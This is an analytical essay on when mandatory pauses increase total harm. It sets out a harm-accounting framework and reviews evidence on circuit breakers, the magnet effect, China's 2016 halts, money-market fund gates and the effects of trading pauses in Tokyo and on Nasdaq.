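# When Mandatory Pauses and Cooling-Off Periods Increase Total Harm

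## What a mandatory pause does and how to count its total harm

A mandatory pause is a stop, meant to be temporary, that a rule or an authority imposes on people or machines that would otherwise carry on. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and legislatures make people wait before they divorce, are sterilized or buy a gun. These pauses are meant to reduce harm, and many do. But people may rush to act before a pause begins, the pause can delay useful actions along with dangerous ones, and an enemy can use the time to rearm. A pause can therefore cause more harm than it prevents.

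Five kinds of pause matter here. A trading halt stops the buying and selling of shares. On November 6, 2026, the Korea Exchange stopped trading in the shares of its benchmark index, the KOSPI, for 20 minutes after the index fell more than 8% from the previous close. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A statutory waiting period is a delay the law requires between asking for something and getting it, such as the months a couple must wait after filing for divorce before a court can end the marriage. In a ceasefire, two armies stop shooting for, say, 72 hours so that aid convoys can reach a besieged town. An automatic stop on an AI agent (a program that does tasks on a computer by itself) freezes the agent when it attempts something risky, such as deleting a customer database, until a person has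 reviewed the action. A moratorium on AI development would forbid companies to train models above a set size for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

### Trigger, scope, length and restart

Each of these pauses has a trigger (the measured condition that starts it), a scope (who and what must stop), a length, and terms for restarting the activity.

A single exchange may set these differently for different purposes. The 20-minute halt in Seoul was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when a price or index moves by a set amount, and it covered everyone trading KOSPI shares. The exchange also has a milder device, called a sidecar, which suspends only program trading, the orders that computers send in baskets. It takes effect when the KOSPI 200 futures index has been down at least 5% for at least one minute. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp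 fall* (2026) reports that program trading stopped for five minutes when the exchange used the sidecar on November 23, 2026.

In Tokyo, the length of a trading pause depends on how soon buy and sell orders match at a permitted price. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) describes how the exchange pauses a single share when its next price would fall outside a set range, typically 1.5% to 3% either side of the last price. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange widens the range every three minutes, and trading resumes as soon as orders match at a price inside it. Half of these pauses at the morning open end within about three minutes. On March 13, 2020, during the pandemic crash, the orders for Toyota shares waiting at 9:00 would have matched at 5,850 yen, down from the previous day's close of 6,309. The exchange delayed the opening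 until 9:09, by which time new orders had raised the price to 5,926. The comparable American rule for single shares imposes a fixed five-minute pause.

Triggers outside markets are often cruder. A waiting period starts whenever anybody applies, so it catches the person who made up their mind a year ago along with the person who made it up this morning. For the first of these people it is a false stop, a pause triggered when there was no danger that it could have reduced. A circuit breaker with a high threshold produces fewer false stops, at the price of starting late. (There are formulas for choosing the trigger and the length, which come later.)

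### Why anyone would pause

There are two common reasons for requiring a pause. Strong emotion fades, so a person who has to wait may drop a plan made in anger or panic. Waiting also gives new information time to arrive, so even a calm person may make a better decision later.

Defenders of trading halts have argued from the beginning that a pause both calms traders and informs them. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) traces official support for halts to the Brady Commission's 1988 report to President Reagan on the October 1987 crash. A year later, Ma, Rao and Sears proposed what they called the "cool off" hypothesis, that halts steady prices by suppressing swings caused by speculation or panic. Greenwald and Stein had meanwhile argued that traders learn little from quoted prices in a fast-moving market, and that an interruption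 lets them find out what others are willing to pay.

The two reasons depend on different conditions. Cooling off works only if the emotion passes by itself during the pause. The information argument holds only if someone produces information during the pause and it reaches the people who will act on it. Tokyo's design meets this condition fairly well because the order book stays open, but a complete shutdown may not. Sifat and Mohamad report the economist Ananth Madhavan's argument that a halt can make the problem worse when some traders know much more than others, and that an exchange would do better to switch to periodic auctions. An AI agent presumably doesn't need to calm down, so the case for stopping one depends entirely on what a human reviewer can learn during the pause.

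Critics of halts dispute both reasons. If a price is falling quickly because of real news, a halt only delays the adjustment. Gerety and Mulherin point to investors who want to sell and could find a buyer, but must keep holding the risk because the market is shut. Sifat and Mohamad, who also discuss this argument in their survey, judge the research on circuit breakers to be mixed and slightly unfavorable. China abandoned its market-wide halt in 2016 almost immediately after introducing it, but exchanges nearly everywhere still use some form of halt.

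### Waiting before the act, or undoing it afterwards

The phrase "cooling-off period" covers two arrangements with very different drawbacks. One is a legally required delay before an act. The other lets a person act at once but gives them some days to undo the act, as when a customer may cancel a large purchase.

A right to undo places almost no burden on somebody who is sure, but it protects only against acts that can be reversed, such as buying a vacuum cleaner, and not against firing a gun. So lawmakers tend to use a delay when the act is final, and the delay burdens everyone. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, makes this point against the usual description of waiting periods as a gentle form of protection. Waiting periods leave every option open, but they apply equally to people whose choices are already well considered. They therefore fail the standard of "asymmetric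 paternalism" that Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed in *Regulation for Conservatives*, under which a rule should help people who are making a mistake while placing little or no burden on the rest.

Grossmann also tested how people who make rules think about delay. A representative sample of Americans capped the number of boxes a stranger could open in a game. The game has 25 boxes worth $20 each, but one of them, picked at random, wipes out all the winnings if opened. Some players had to decide on the spot, some had to wait a day first, and some could decide at once and revise the next day. The rule-makers did not relax the cap for players who had a night to think, and the data favored "no effect" over "some effect" by about 12 to 1. Another group of rule-makers could impose the one-day wait themselves, and those who did set much the same caps as those who did not. They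 believed that waiting would make players a little more cautious, but they treated it as a restriction on top of the cap. The experiment does not show whether a day's wait improves anyone's decisions. It does suggest that when a legislature adopts a waiting period, the burden of waiting will probably add to the burden of existing limits.

### The accounting

Total harm means all the harm before, during and after a pause, to everyone affected. What matters is how it changes because the pause rule exists:

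*Change in total harm = anticipation cost + waiting cost + displacement + preparation cost + restart cost − prevented harm*

A positive result means that the rule does more harm than good. The terms are:

- Anticipation cost is the harm people cause by acting early because they expect a pause.
- Waiting cost is the harm that goes on or builds up because the pause holds back a helpful action.
- Displacement is the movement of the paused activity to a place, product or actor that the pause does not cover, and the sum counts the harm done there.
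- Preparation cost is the harm that follows when an opponent uses the pause to become more dangerous.
- Restart cost is the extra harm when the activity resumes, from backlog, lost information or a sudden catch-up.
- Prevented harm is the harm that would have occurred without the pause and does not occur with it.

A hypothetical ceasefire shows how the terms combine. Two armies agree to stop fighting for ten days, starting on Monday. Over the weekend before, both rush to seize ground, and 20 people die. During the truce, a relief column cannot advance to a besieged town, and 30 people there die of hunger and untreated illness. Some units move to a front the agreement does not cover and kill 15 people. One army brings up artillery that later kills 10 more people than it otherwise would have, and confusion on the first morning of renewed fighting kills another 10. These deaths total 85, but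 the truce prevents an offensive that would have killed 100 people, so the net result is −15 deaths and the truce helps.

If the negotiators double the length of the pause, people keep dying from the siege at the same rate. But the offensive would have been almost over by day ten anyway, so the extra time prevents only 10 more deaths.

| | Ten days | Twenty days |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation cost | 20 | 20 |
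| Waiting cost | 30 | 60 |
| Displacement | 15 | 15 |
| Preparation cost | 10 | 10 |
| Restart cost | 10 | 10 |
| Prevented harm | −100 | −110 |
| Change in total harm | −15 | +5 |

The same truce between the same armies now does net harm, because the second ten days cause 30 deaths and prevent only 10. If both numbers rise at a steady rate after day ten, the truce starts to do net harm halfway through day eighteen. Even this estimate favors the longer truce, since it assumes that an army gains nothing from having twice as long to bring up artillery.

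The ten-day result is also fragile because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the offensive would have killed 80 people instead of 100, the short truce would also come out at +5. Prevented harm is the hardest of the six terms to measure, because it consists of events that did not happen.

Adding up harm one pause at a time also leaves out harm from the rule itself, which can lead people to act in anticipation of a pause on days when none occurs. Traders who fear a halt may rush to sell on an afternoon when the index stops just short of the trigger. A fair account of Seoul's circuit breaker would have to cover every trading day of 2026, including days without a halt.

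### Compared with what?

The right way to judge a pause is to compare what happened with what would have happened on the same day without the rule. Comparing conditions just before the pause with those after it can mislead, because pauses start when things are already bad. Suppose an index drops 8%, the exchange halts trading, and the index then steadies. The halt may have steadied it, or the selling may have been about to end anyway. If the index instead falls another 5%, the halt may have worsened the panic, or the news may have been bad enough to cause the further drop by itself.

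American agencies are supposed to make this comparison under Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Both the original 2003 text and a 2023 draft revision encourage a "no-action" baseline (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). Agencies should forecast the world without the regulation, allowing for changes in the market and for how far people comply with existing rules. The budget office rescinded the revised version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so this advice still applies.

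Kasahara and Yamada's figures show how much the comparison matters. They studied the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo exchange from 2014 to 2021, using about 873,000 daily observations, about 9% of which had a pause at the morning open. A plain regression, even one that allows for differences between companies and between days, links pauses to higher volatility in the half hour after trading starts. This link does not establish that pauses raise volatility, because the exchange pauses a share when big news has come out overnight, and big news makes prices jump whether or not there is a pause. Statisticians call this a selection problem because the paused cases were different from the start.

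Kasahara and Yamada got around this problem by using a quirk of Tokyo's rules. Tokyo sets its limits in yen, in steps, so shares at different prices can move by different percentages before a pause. If a share at 1,000 yen and a share at 1,400 yen may both move by 30 yen, the first pauses after a 3% move and the second after about 2.1%. That difference has nothing to do with the morning's news. By comparing shares that were more and less likely to pause for this arbitrary reason, they found that a pause cuts later volatility by about 31%, whereas the unfair comparison had suggested that a pause increases it.

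This is good evidence about single pauses, but it does not establish how total harm changes. It applies to shares close enough to the limit for the yen steps to make the difference. More importantly, every trader in the sample knew about the rule, so if the prospect of a pause changes how people trade in general, it affects paused and unpaused shares alike and mostly cancels out of the comparison. In a 2019 study that Kasahara and Yamada discuss at length, Hautsch and Horvath compared pauses on the American exchange Nasdaq with similar price moves from before the rule existed, which comes nearer to showing what would happen without the rule. They found higher volatility after a pause, but much else about the market may have changed between the two periods.

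### Whose harm?

The identity also needs a common unit, and people disagree about what belongs in the sum in ways that better measurement will not resolve. Some lawmakers who require a wait before an abortion count each abortion that does not take place as prevented harm. A woman who wanted an abortion but was delayed past a legal or medical limit would count the same outcome as a harm. With assisted dying, some people see a delay as additional days of suffering, and others see it as a last chance for the patient to reconsider.

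Money raises a milder version of the problem. Toyota's nine-minute pause raised the opening price by 76 yen a share, so those who sold at the open gained as much as those who bought lost. A lost profit harms the trader, but it may add nothing to total harm if somebody else gains the same amount. Even in Grossmann's box game, most rule-makers thought the average player would open too many boxes, meaning more than the rule-maker considered right, but a player who enjoys a gamble has made no mistake by their own standards.

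A figure for total harm therefore means little unless readers know who did the counting, so later sections include that information with each result. The 31% figure for Tokyo is a fall in volatility, which exchanges and regulators want. The study appeared in a working-paper series of the exchange's parent company, and it did not measure how the wait harmed shareholders who needed to sell at nine o'clock.

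## The rush before a halt

People who know what will start a pause can act before it starts. In markets, traders rush to trade before a halt, and their trades push prices towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The rush causes harm even when no halt follows.

### Why a calm trader would sell early

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that traders can rush to trade before a halt even without panicking. In his two-period model, the key traders have no special information about what a share is worth but have to trade anyway, like a fund that must raise cash to pay its investors. Without a halt rule, they split their orders between the two periods, because a large order moves the price against whoever places it. With a halt rule and a price close to the limit, anyone who leaves part of an order for later may find the market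 shut. So they trade more in the first period, which moves the price further than it otherwise would and makes a halt more likely.

A made-up example gives the size of the incentive. A fund must sell 10,000 shares today. Selling *x* thousand at once lowers the price it gets by *x* cents on each of them, and the price recovers before the next sale. The cheapest plan is two lots of 5,000, at a cost of 5 cents a share. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a halt blocks the second sale, and that each share left unsold would cost the fund 28 cents. If the fund sells *x* thousand shares first, its expected cost, in tens of dollars, is

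*x*² + 0.5(10 − *x*)² + 0.5 × 28(10 − *x*)

which is smallest when *x* is 8. The fund sells 8,000 shares at once and pushes the price down by 8 cents instead of 5. If other funds do the same sum, their combined selling raises the chance of a halt above 50%, and each of them should then sell even more in the first round.

Because these traders are already calm, a pause that calms people doesn't reduce the rush. They would wait only if they were less likely to be shut out or would lose less if they were.

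Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that closes two linked markets, a main one and a smaller one. Under such a rule, traders move some of their business to the smaller market. Price swings and ease of trading both decrease on the main market and increase on the smaller one. If the main exchange looked only at its own prices, it could conclude that the rule had calmed the market.

### Two investors and a market about to close

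Subrahmanyam took the need to trade as given. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derived it from disagreement between investors, which let them study whether a halt leaves those investors better or worse off. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) set out the core of the model in an earlier draft.

A single share represents the whole stock market and pays one dividend at the end of the day, and there is also a riskless bond. Two investors disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. One is right. The other becomes more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news, and so is usually the pessimist after a large fall in prices. Because they disagree, the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more stock than the optimist's own wealth would pay for. Each investor maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth, so neither will accept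 any chance of ending the day with nothing.

Trading in the share closes for the rest of the day if its price falls below

(1 − α)*S*₀

where *S*₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted drop, 0.07 for a 7% rule.

Once the market closes, an optimist who still owes money can't sell shares to repay it if bad news arrives, so a borrowed position could wipe the optimist out. The optimist therefore has to be free of debt by the close. Without borrowing, investors can hold only what their own wealth pays for, and all the shares can be held only if the pessimist puts everything into them. The price has to fall until the pessimist is willing to do that. It then depends on the pessimist's beliefs alone, however small a part of the market's wealth the pessimist owns.

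In a market that never closes, the price is roughly an average of the two investors' valuations of the share, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the optimist values it at 110 and the pessimist at 90. If the optimist has 80% of the wealth, the price is about 106 without a halt rule and 90 at the moment of a halt. If the optimist has only 20%, the two prices are about 94 and 90. The price has further to fall when confident borrowers hold most of the wealth, so the rule amplifies volatility most when pessimists own little, a finding that Chen, Petukhov and Wang called surprising.

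As the price falls towards the trigger, the optimist starts selling shares to repay loans. Bad news then lowers the price both by reducing the expected dividend and by making a halt more likely. Volatility therefore rises as the trigger gets closer, and the price becomes more likely to reach it within, say, the next ten minutes than it would be in the same market without a rule. This difference in probability is negligible when the price is far from the trigger, grows as the price approaches it, and disappears at the very end, when the price would almost certainly have reached that level anyway. As a result, regulators who choose a threshold using price records from before the rule existed will underestimate how often it will stop the market.

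In the 2017 draft, a tighter trigger lowers the typical gap between a day's highest and lowest price and makes very wide gaps rarer, simply because trading stops. But it can also raise moment-to-moment volatility on the median day. Judging the rule by daily ranges could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by minute-to-minute swings.

The draft and the published 2024 version differ on welfare, and the published one should replace the draft. In the draft, investors trade to share risk, and a halt makes them worse off by stopping them. In the published version, a halt does harm on balance if most trading shares risk, but it can do good if most trading is irrational speculation, because it prevents people from making bets that hurt them. So even in a model with a strong magnet effect, a halt doesn't always increase total harm.

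Theorists broadly agree that prices are pulled toward the threshold for a halt, which is called the magnet effect. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the effect becomes more likely near the threshold in models that track prices there. The center also reports that in most models any stoppage is a loss compared with unimpeded trading, although Kodres and O'Brien described cases in 1994 where limiting prices benefits society. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* derives the magnet effect with different mathematics, using a price that reacts to investors' own estimates of how likely a halt is. In that model, the effect is weaker when the trigger is based on volatility instead of price.

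### Testing the model on American futures

American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, the main American share index, falls 7% from the previous close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. These market-wide halts are rare, so Chen and his co-authors looked for a test that did not need one. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how they took transaction records from 2013 to 2020 for E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely track the index, and calculated how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each point.

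As the market neared the threshold for a halt, volatility rose at an increasing rate. Trading volume also rose, and large moves became more skewed towards falls. These patterns all match the model.

The result also fits a simpler explanation, that bad news caused most of the volatility. The first trigger is always 7% below the previous day's close, so a market close to it has nearly always had a terrible day, and terrible days are volatile with or without a rule. The two explanations can be separated only after a first halt, when the next trigger is 13% and a market down 8% is further from a halt than it was when down 6%. In those years, a first halt occurred on just four days, all in March 2020. The test therefore supports the model but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

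In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) used the same futures contract and found that prices departed systematically from fundamental value, mostly by overshooting. In their view, simple, transparent halt rules are attractive but prevent the market from pricing news as it arrives, which gives traders bad incentives.

### China's four trading days

The magnet effect is well known largely because of China. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45% between June and August 2015. The securities regulator responded with a market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect on January 1, 2016. A move of 5% from the previous close would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would close the market for the day.

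On January 4, the first trading day under the new rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which triggered a 15-minute halt. At 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7% and the market closed for the day. On January 7 the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors in China had been able to trade shares for about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule from January 8. The market had lost more than 10% of its value in four trading days.

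Many commentators blamed the rule. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested that view in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second records of Chinese index futures, and found only partial support for the magnet effect. As the index approached a trigger, a further fall in price became no more likely, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. But price jumps, sudden leaps too large to count as ordinary movement, became significantly more likely, especially downward jumps. The distance to the trigger still predicted jumps after they allowed for recent returns, volatility and how easy it was to trade.

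They also used a comparison period without circuit breakers, in which the CSI 300 moved enough that the rule would have halted trading. In that period, the distance to the hypothetical trigger did not predict jumps. This comparison comes closer to showing what would have happened without the rule than the American futures test does. Their order data also fit Subrahmanyam's account. Just before a halt, traders demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of standing offers did not change significantly.

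The study's main weakness is its small sample. The rule lasted four days and stopped the market on two of them, so the observations near a trigger come from a few minutes of trading. Jian and colleagues also judge that no major economic news arrived during those days. If they are wrong, some of the jumps were responses to news.

Kim, Suardi and Zhao reach a harsher conclusion in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*. They compared A-shares with B-shares, two classes of Chinese stock, to see how the halts spilled over from one to the other. They concluded that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment, and increased volatility and speculation. The two teams disagree about volatility, perhaps partly because they define it differently. Jian and colleagues excluded jumps from their measure, and a measure that included them could well have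 risen.

China also limits how far each share may move in a day, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that these limits, by contrast, calm trading as prices approach them. Findings elsewhere are mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes a study of 345 Taiwanese shares in 1998 and 1999, in which prices sped up markedly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. This seems to fit buyers' fear of missing a rise better than sellers' fear of being trapped. Researchers also found a magnet effect in Korea, but Arak and Cook found that prices of American Treasury bond futures tended to turn back before reaching the limit. These results apply only loosely to market-wide halts, because in some markets traders can keep dealing at the limit price.

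### Money market funds in March 2020

The most careful evidence of a rush comes from money market funds rather than the stock market. These funds take cash from companies and households, lend it out for short periods, and promise that investors can withdraw their money on any day. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies, and some of those loans are hard to sell quickly, so investors have a reason to leave before others do.

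After a run on prime money market funds in 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the funds a way to stop future runs. From October 2016, a prime fund could block withdrawals for up to ten business days (a "gate") or charge a fee of up to 2% on them if its weekly liquid assets (cash, and assets that turn into cash within a week) fell below 30% of the total. Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the reform. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, argued that gates and fees would reduce the risk of runs. Kara Stein, another commissioner, warned that as a gate became more likely, investors would have "a strong incentive to rush to redeem ahead of others".

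In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $96 billion from institutional prime funds within two weeks, around 30% of the funds' assets. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, asked whether the gates had made the run worse. They compared each fund's daily flows from February 6 to March 20 with the latest figure for weekly liquid assets that investors could see. That figure made no difference in normal weeks, but from March 9, a fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) lost an extra 0.9% of its assets each day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The link was strongest among funds whose liquid share was already below 40%, which were nearest the trigger.

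One objection is that investors fled because the funds were short of cash, and would have done so even without the prospect of a gate. Li and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, tried several ways to separate the two explanations.

In 2020, a fund's daily liquid assets, the share it can turn into cash overnight, had no detectable effect on withdrawals. Funds publish this figure every day, as they do weekly liquid assets, and a worried investor should care about it at least as much, but it has no connection with gates. In September 2008, prime funds lost a similar share of their assets in a similar time, and no gates existed. Withdrawals then were far less sensitive to a fund's weekly liquid assets (a coefficient of 0.02, against 0.14 in 2020), and they did not speed up as a fund's weekly liquid assets approached 30%.

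Withdrawals could also have been draining the funds' liquid assets, rather than low liquidity causing the withdrawals. To address this, Li and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in liquidity that the run itself could not have influenced. They calculated how many of the loans each fund held at the end of February would fall due on each day of the crisis. Each dollar falling due raised liquid assets by about 60 cents. Funds that happened to have more loans maturing had smaller withdrawals.

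Of the three checks, the daily-assets check is the most persuasive evidence about gates, because it compares two measures of liquidity in the same funds on the same days, and investors reacted only to the one tied to gates. The instrument rules out backward causation, but a maturing loan both makes a fund more liquid and moves it away from the trigger, so the instrument can't show which of the two reassured people. The 2008 comparison is flawed because the official weekly figure did not exist then, and investors could hardly react to a number nobody published.

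Even so, the $96 billion does not measure the effect of the gates. Investors also withdrew about 30% of these funds' assets in 2008, when there were no gates to fear. Li and colleagues show that the rule worsened the run at funds near the trigger, but their comparison between funds does not establish how much smaller the total would have been without the rule.

However much the possibility of gates added to withdrawals, it brought little benefit. Only one fund, Northern Institutional Prime Obligations, fell below the 30% threshold for weekly liquid assets, and it imposed neither a gate nor a fee. Gates therefore prevented no harm, while the rush reduced funding for the banks and companies that borrow from these funds. Withdrawals slowed only after the Federal Reserve began lending against the funds' assets on March 23, 2020. In July 2023 the SEC removed the funds' power to impose gates and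 stopped tying fees to the 30% threshold.

### Traders who held back

American share trading stopped four times that same month, and here the people who run exchanges report no rush at all. The main study comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's global body. Its announcement, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, describes a comparison of trades and quotes before and after the halts. The researchers chose shares from the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Right before the halts, traders tended to place fewer aggressive orders. ASX's *An Australian perspective on circuit breakers and market quality* calls this the "holding back" hypothesis. (The federation also reports calmer markets after trading resumed, which is a separate question.)

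American exchanges reached the same conclusion in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). It notes that on March 11, 2020, the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but didn't reach the first trigger. On the four days with halts, the index kept falling after trading reopened, to lows between 8.01% and 12.18%, but never reached the second trigger, at 13%. The group took this to mean that the market was settling on its own and that neither trigger was drawing prices down toward it.

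Both bodies represent exchanges, which designed the halts and would like to keep them. That doesn't justify dismissing the data, but the working group's reasoning is weak. The magnet effect concerns how the market reaches the trigger, so a further fall after the halt doesn't rule out a rush before it. A single day on which the index stopped at 6% is also weak evidence.

More importantly, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. On March 9 the index had fallen 7% by 9:34 a.m., four minutes into trading. On March 12 the fall took under six minutes, and on March 16 it took one second. The bad news had arrived overnight, and index futures had already fallen by the most their own rules allowed, so traders had almost no time to see the halt coming and trade before it. The market slid gradually only on March 18, from about 10:45 a.m. until the halt at 12:56 p.m., so most of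 what we can learn from the four halts about a slow approach has to come from that day.

Chen drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same month. He told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the trigger, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### What could reconcile the findings

Differences in the cost of being shut out explain much of the conflict. An American trader who failed to sell before the 7% halt had to wait 15 minutes, while a Chinese trader in the same position had to wait until the next day. A company treasurer with cash in a prime fund could lose access to it for up to ten business days. In the made-up example above, cutting the cost of an unsold share from 28 cents to 10 eliminates the rush by bringing the fund's first sale back down to 5,000 shares.

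The model of Chen and his co-authors describes a long closure, since its market stays shut until the end of the day. The oldest American case also ended in a long closure. On October 27, 1997, a 4.54% fall in the Dow Jones index stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. Prices dropped again as soon as the market reopened, and by 3:30 they had reached a second trigger that closed it for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group's history, people in the industry came to believe that the triggers may have added to the selling because they were low and close together, and the second one ended the session. China copied that arrangement almost exactly, and the ASX manager Ben Jackson calls the Chinese triggers perhaps "too low and too close".

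| Case | Penalty for acting too late | Trading time to see it coming | Reported rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, March 2020, 7% trigger | 15 minutes | One second to about two hours | None (World Federation of Exchanges, MWCB Working Group) |
| US shares, October 1997, second trigger | Rest of the day | 24 minutes | Possible (MWCB Working Group) |
| Chinese shares, January 2016, 7% trigger | Rest of the day | One to seven minutes | Yes, as price jumps (Jian and colleagues) |
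| US prime funds, March 2020 | Up to ten business days | Days | Yes (Li and colleagues) |

This pattern fits the theory but does not test it, because there are only four cases and they differ in many other ways. The Chinese row also counts only the time after the first halt ended. It leaves out the 15 minutes of the halt itself, when traders could not trade but could think about the second trigger.

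What people expect to learn during the pause may also matter. In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2018) tested this in laboratory markets with and without a circuit breaker. Eighty students at the University of California, Santa Cruz traded in groups of four. Each held one share, which would pay 20 points if the market was safe. If it was not, everyone still holding a share would have to sell, and each sale lowered the price for the next seller, from 8 points to 6, 4 and 2. Every four seconds, everyone saw an imperfect signal of which outcome was coming. In the sessions with a circuit breaker, two attempts to sell within three seconds of each other froze the market for ten seconds.

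When the signals were right only 53% of the time, the rule made people sell about three seconds earlier and lowered their welfare, measured as a percentage of the best possible result, by 5.6 percentage points. When the signals were right 67.5% of the time, the rule did not significantly change the timing of the first sale, and welfare rose by 6.7 points. The freeze gave players two more signals, which were useful only if they were accurate. The evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. In the second half of the rounds, when players had more experience, the harm shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the benefit grew stronger.

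A ten-day gate seems bad on both counts because it is long and offers nothing useful to a company that must pay wages on Friday. A 15-minute halt in shares is short, and traders can use it to read the news and look at other traders' orders. That would explain why investors ran from the funds but held back in the stock market during the same two weeks of March. The American rule does include one long closure, after a 20% fall, but the working group declined to say whether it has a magnet effect because it had no data.

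## What follows a trading halt

During most trading halts, the exchange stops executing trades but keeps accepting orders. It uses the waiting orders to find a price at which trading can restart. Researchers disagree about whether the market is calmer afterwards, and the two most careful studies, one of Nasdaq and one of Tokyo, reach opposite conclusions. A halt can also unsettle prices elsewhere, because shares, funds and futures depend on one another and a halt often stops only some of them.

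### How trading stops and restarts

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the European Union's securities regulator, describes the steps that European exchanges typically follow. When an order would trade at a price outside the permitted range, the exchange rejects it or fills only part of it, and stops continuous trading in that share. Some exchanges then freeze all orders for a while. An auction period follows, in which traders can place, change or cancel orders but nothing executes. The exchange ends this period at a random moment, which makes it harder to distort the price with a last-second order.

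Trading then resumes at the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose that at $99 buyers want 400 shares and sellers offer 1,000, while at $98 buyers want 900 and sellers offer 700. Only 400 shares could trade at $99 but 700 could at $98, so the share reopens at $98. If the auction price would still fall outside the permitted range, the exchange extends the halt. In 2016, halts averaged about four minutes on most of the European exchanges in the study, but twelve minutes in Brussels.

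### Nasdaq: wilder trading after the pause

American regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual shares after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell faster than ever before. A pause began when a share's price moved more than 10% within five minutes. From April 2013, regulators gradually replaced this rule with one that set the trigger 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes.

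In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, a 2017 draft of their 2019 study, Hautsch and Horvath counted 1,513 such pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014. Only 195, in 166 shares, had enough trading before and after the pause to measure its effects. For comparison, they used 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010, before the rule existed, when the same shares moved more than 5% in five minutes.

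Their method, difference-in-differences, compares two changes. If volatility rises from 50 to 400 around a pause, and rose from 50 to 200 around a similar move in the same share before the rule, the increases are 350 and 150. The estimated effect of the pause is the difference, 200.

Volatility after a pause was about twice as high as after the comparison moves, and it stayed high for about 30 minutes. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept, was about 20% wider for an hour. Investors pay this gap when they buy and sell, so a wider spread makes trading more expensive. Both effects are restart costs, although volatility and spreads were also higher than for the comparison moves before the pause began, which is consistent with the magnet effect.

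Hautsch and Horvath also found that pauses helped after sharp rises. Without a pause, the price usually kept climbing for a few more minutes before it settled, whereas the orders waiting during a pause indicated the eventual price within about a minute. After sharp falls, prices settled quickly either way, so a pause added little. But this result leaves out 37 pauses after which the price did not settle within an hour and, judging by the sample sizes, only about 24 of the 1,755 comparison moves. If so, prices failed to settle far more often after a pause than without one, and the benefit is smaller than it looks.

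The comparison may overstate how much pauses increase volatility. The price moves used for comparison only had to exceed 5%, while for most of the period a pause required a move of more than 10%. Some of the paused shares had therefore probably suffered bigger shocks, which would have made later trading more volatile even without a pause. Hautsch and Horvath checked that general market conditions were similar in the two periods, but that check does not cover the size of the shocks.

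### Tokyo: calmer trading after the pause

Kasahara and Yamada used the yen steps in Tokyo's rules to avoid comparing different periods. They estimate that a pause cuts volatility by about 31% in the first half hour of trading. The effect faded through the morning, to about 10% in the half hour starting 90 minutes after the opening.

They also found that a pause narrowed the bid-ask spread by 7.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), when the average spread was about 17. This estimate is less secure because it depends on an adjustment for tick size, the smallest step by which a share's price can change, relative to the price itself. Without it, the estimated narrowing is 50 basis points, which is impossible for a typical share because it exceeds the whole spread. The volatility estimate changes much less when they add or remove adjustments.

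Records of individual orders show that the calm comes from new orders, which had reversed about 14% of the price move that set off the pause by the time trading began. Most of the reversal came from traders who placed new orders against the move, at prices good enough to shift the auction price. Traders who were willing to accept any price tended to push the price further in the direction of the original move.

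Nasdaq traders behaved similarly during pauses. Buy orders built up after a price fall, and sell orders built up after a rise. Traders later canceled about 70% of the orders they placed during a pause, compared with more than 80% at normal times, so the pause orders seem to have been fairly serious. Both studies support the information argument for halts, since people who think the price has moved too far do come forward when given a few minutes.

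### Why the answers differ

Kasahara and Yamada say that the disagreement could come from the methods or from the markets, and that neither study can separate the two.

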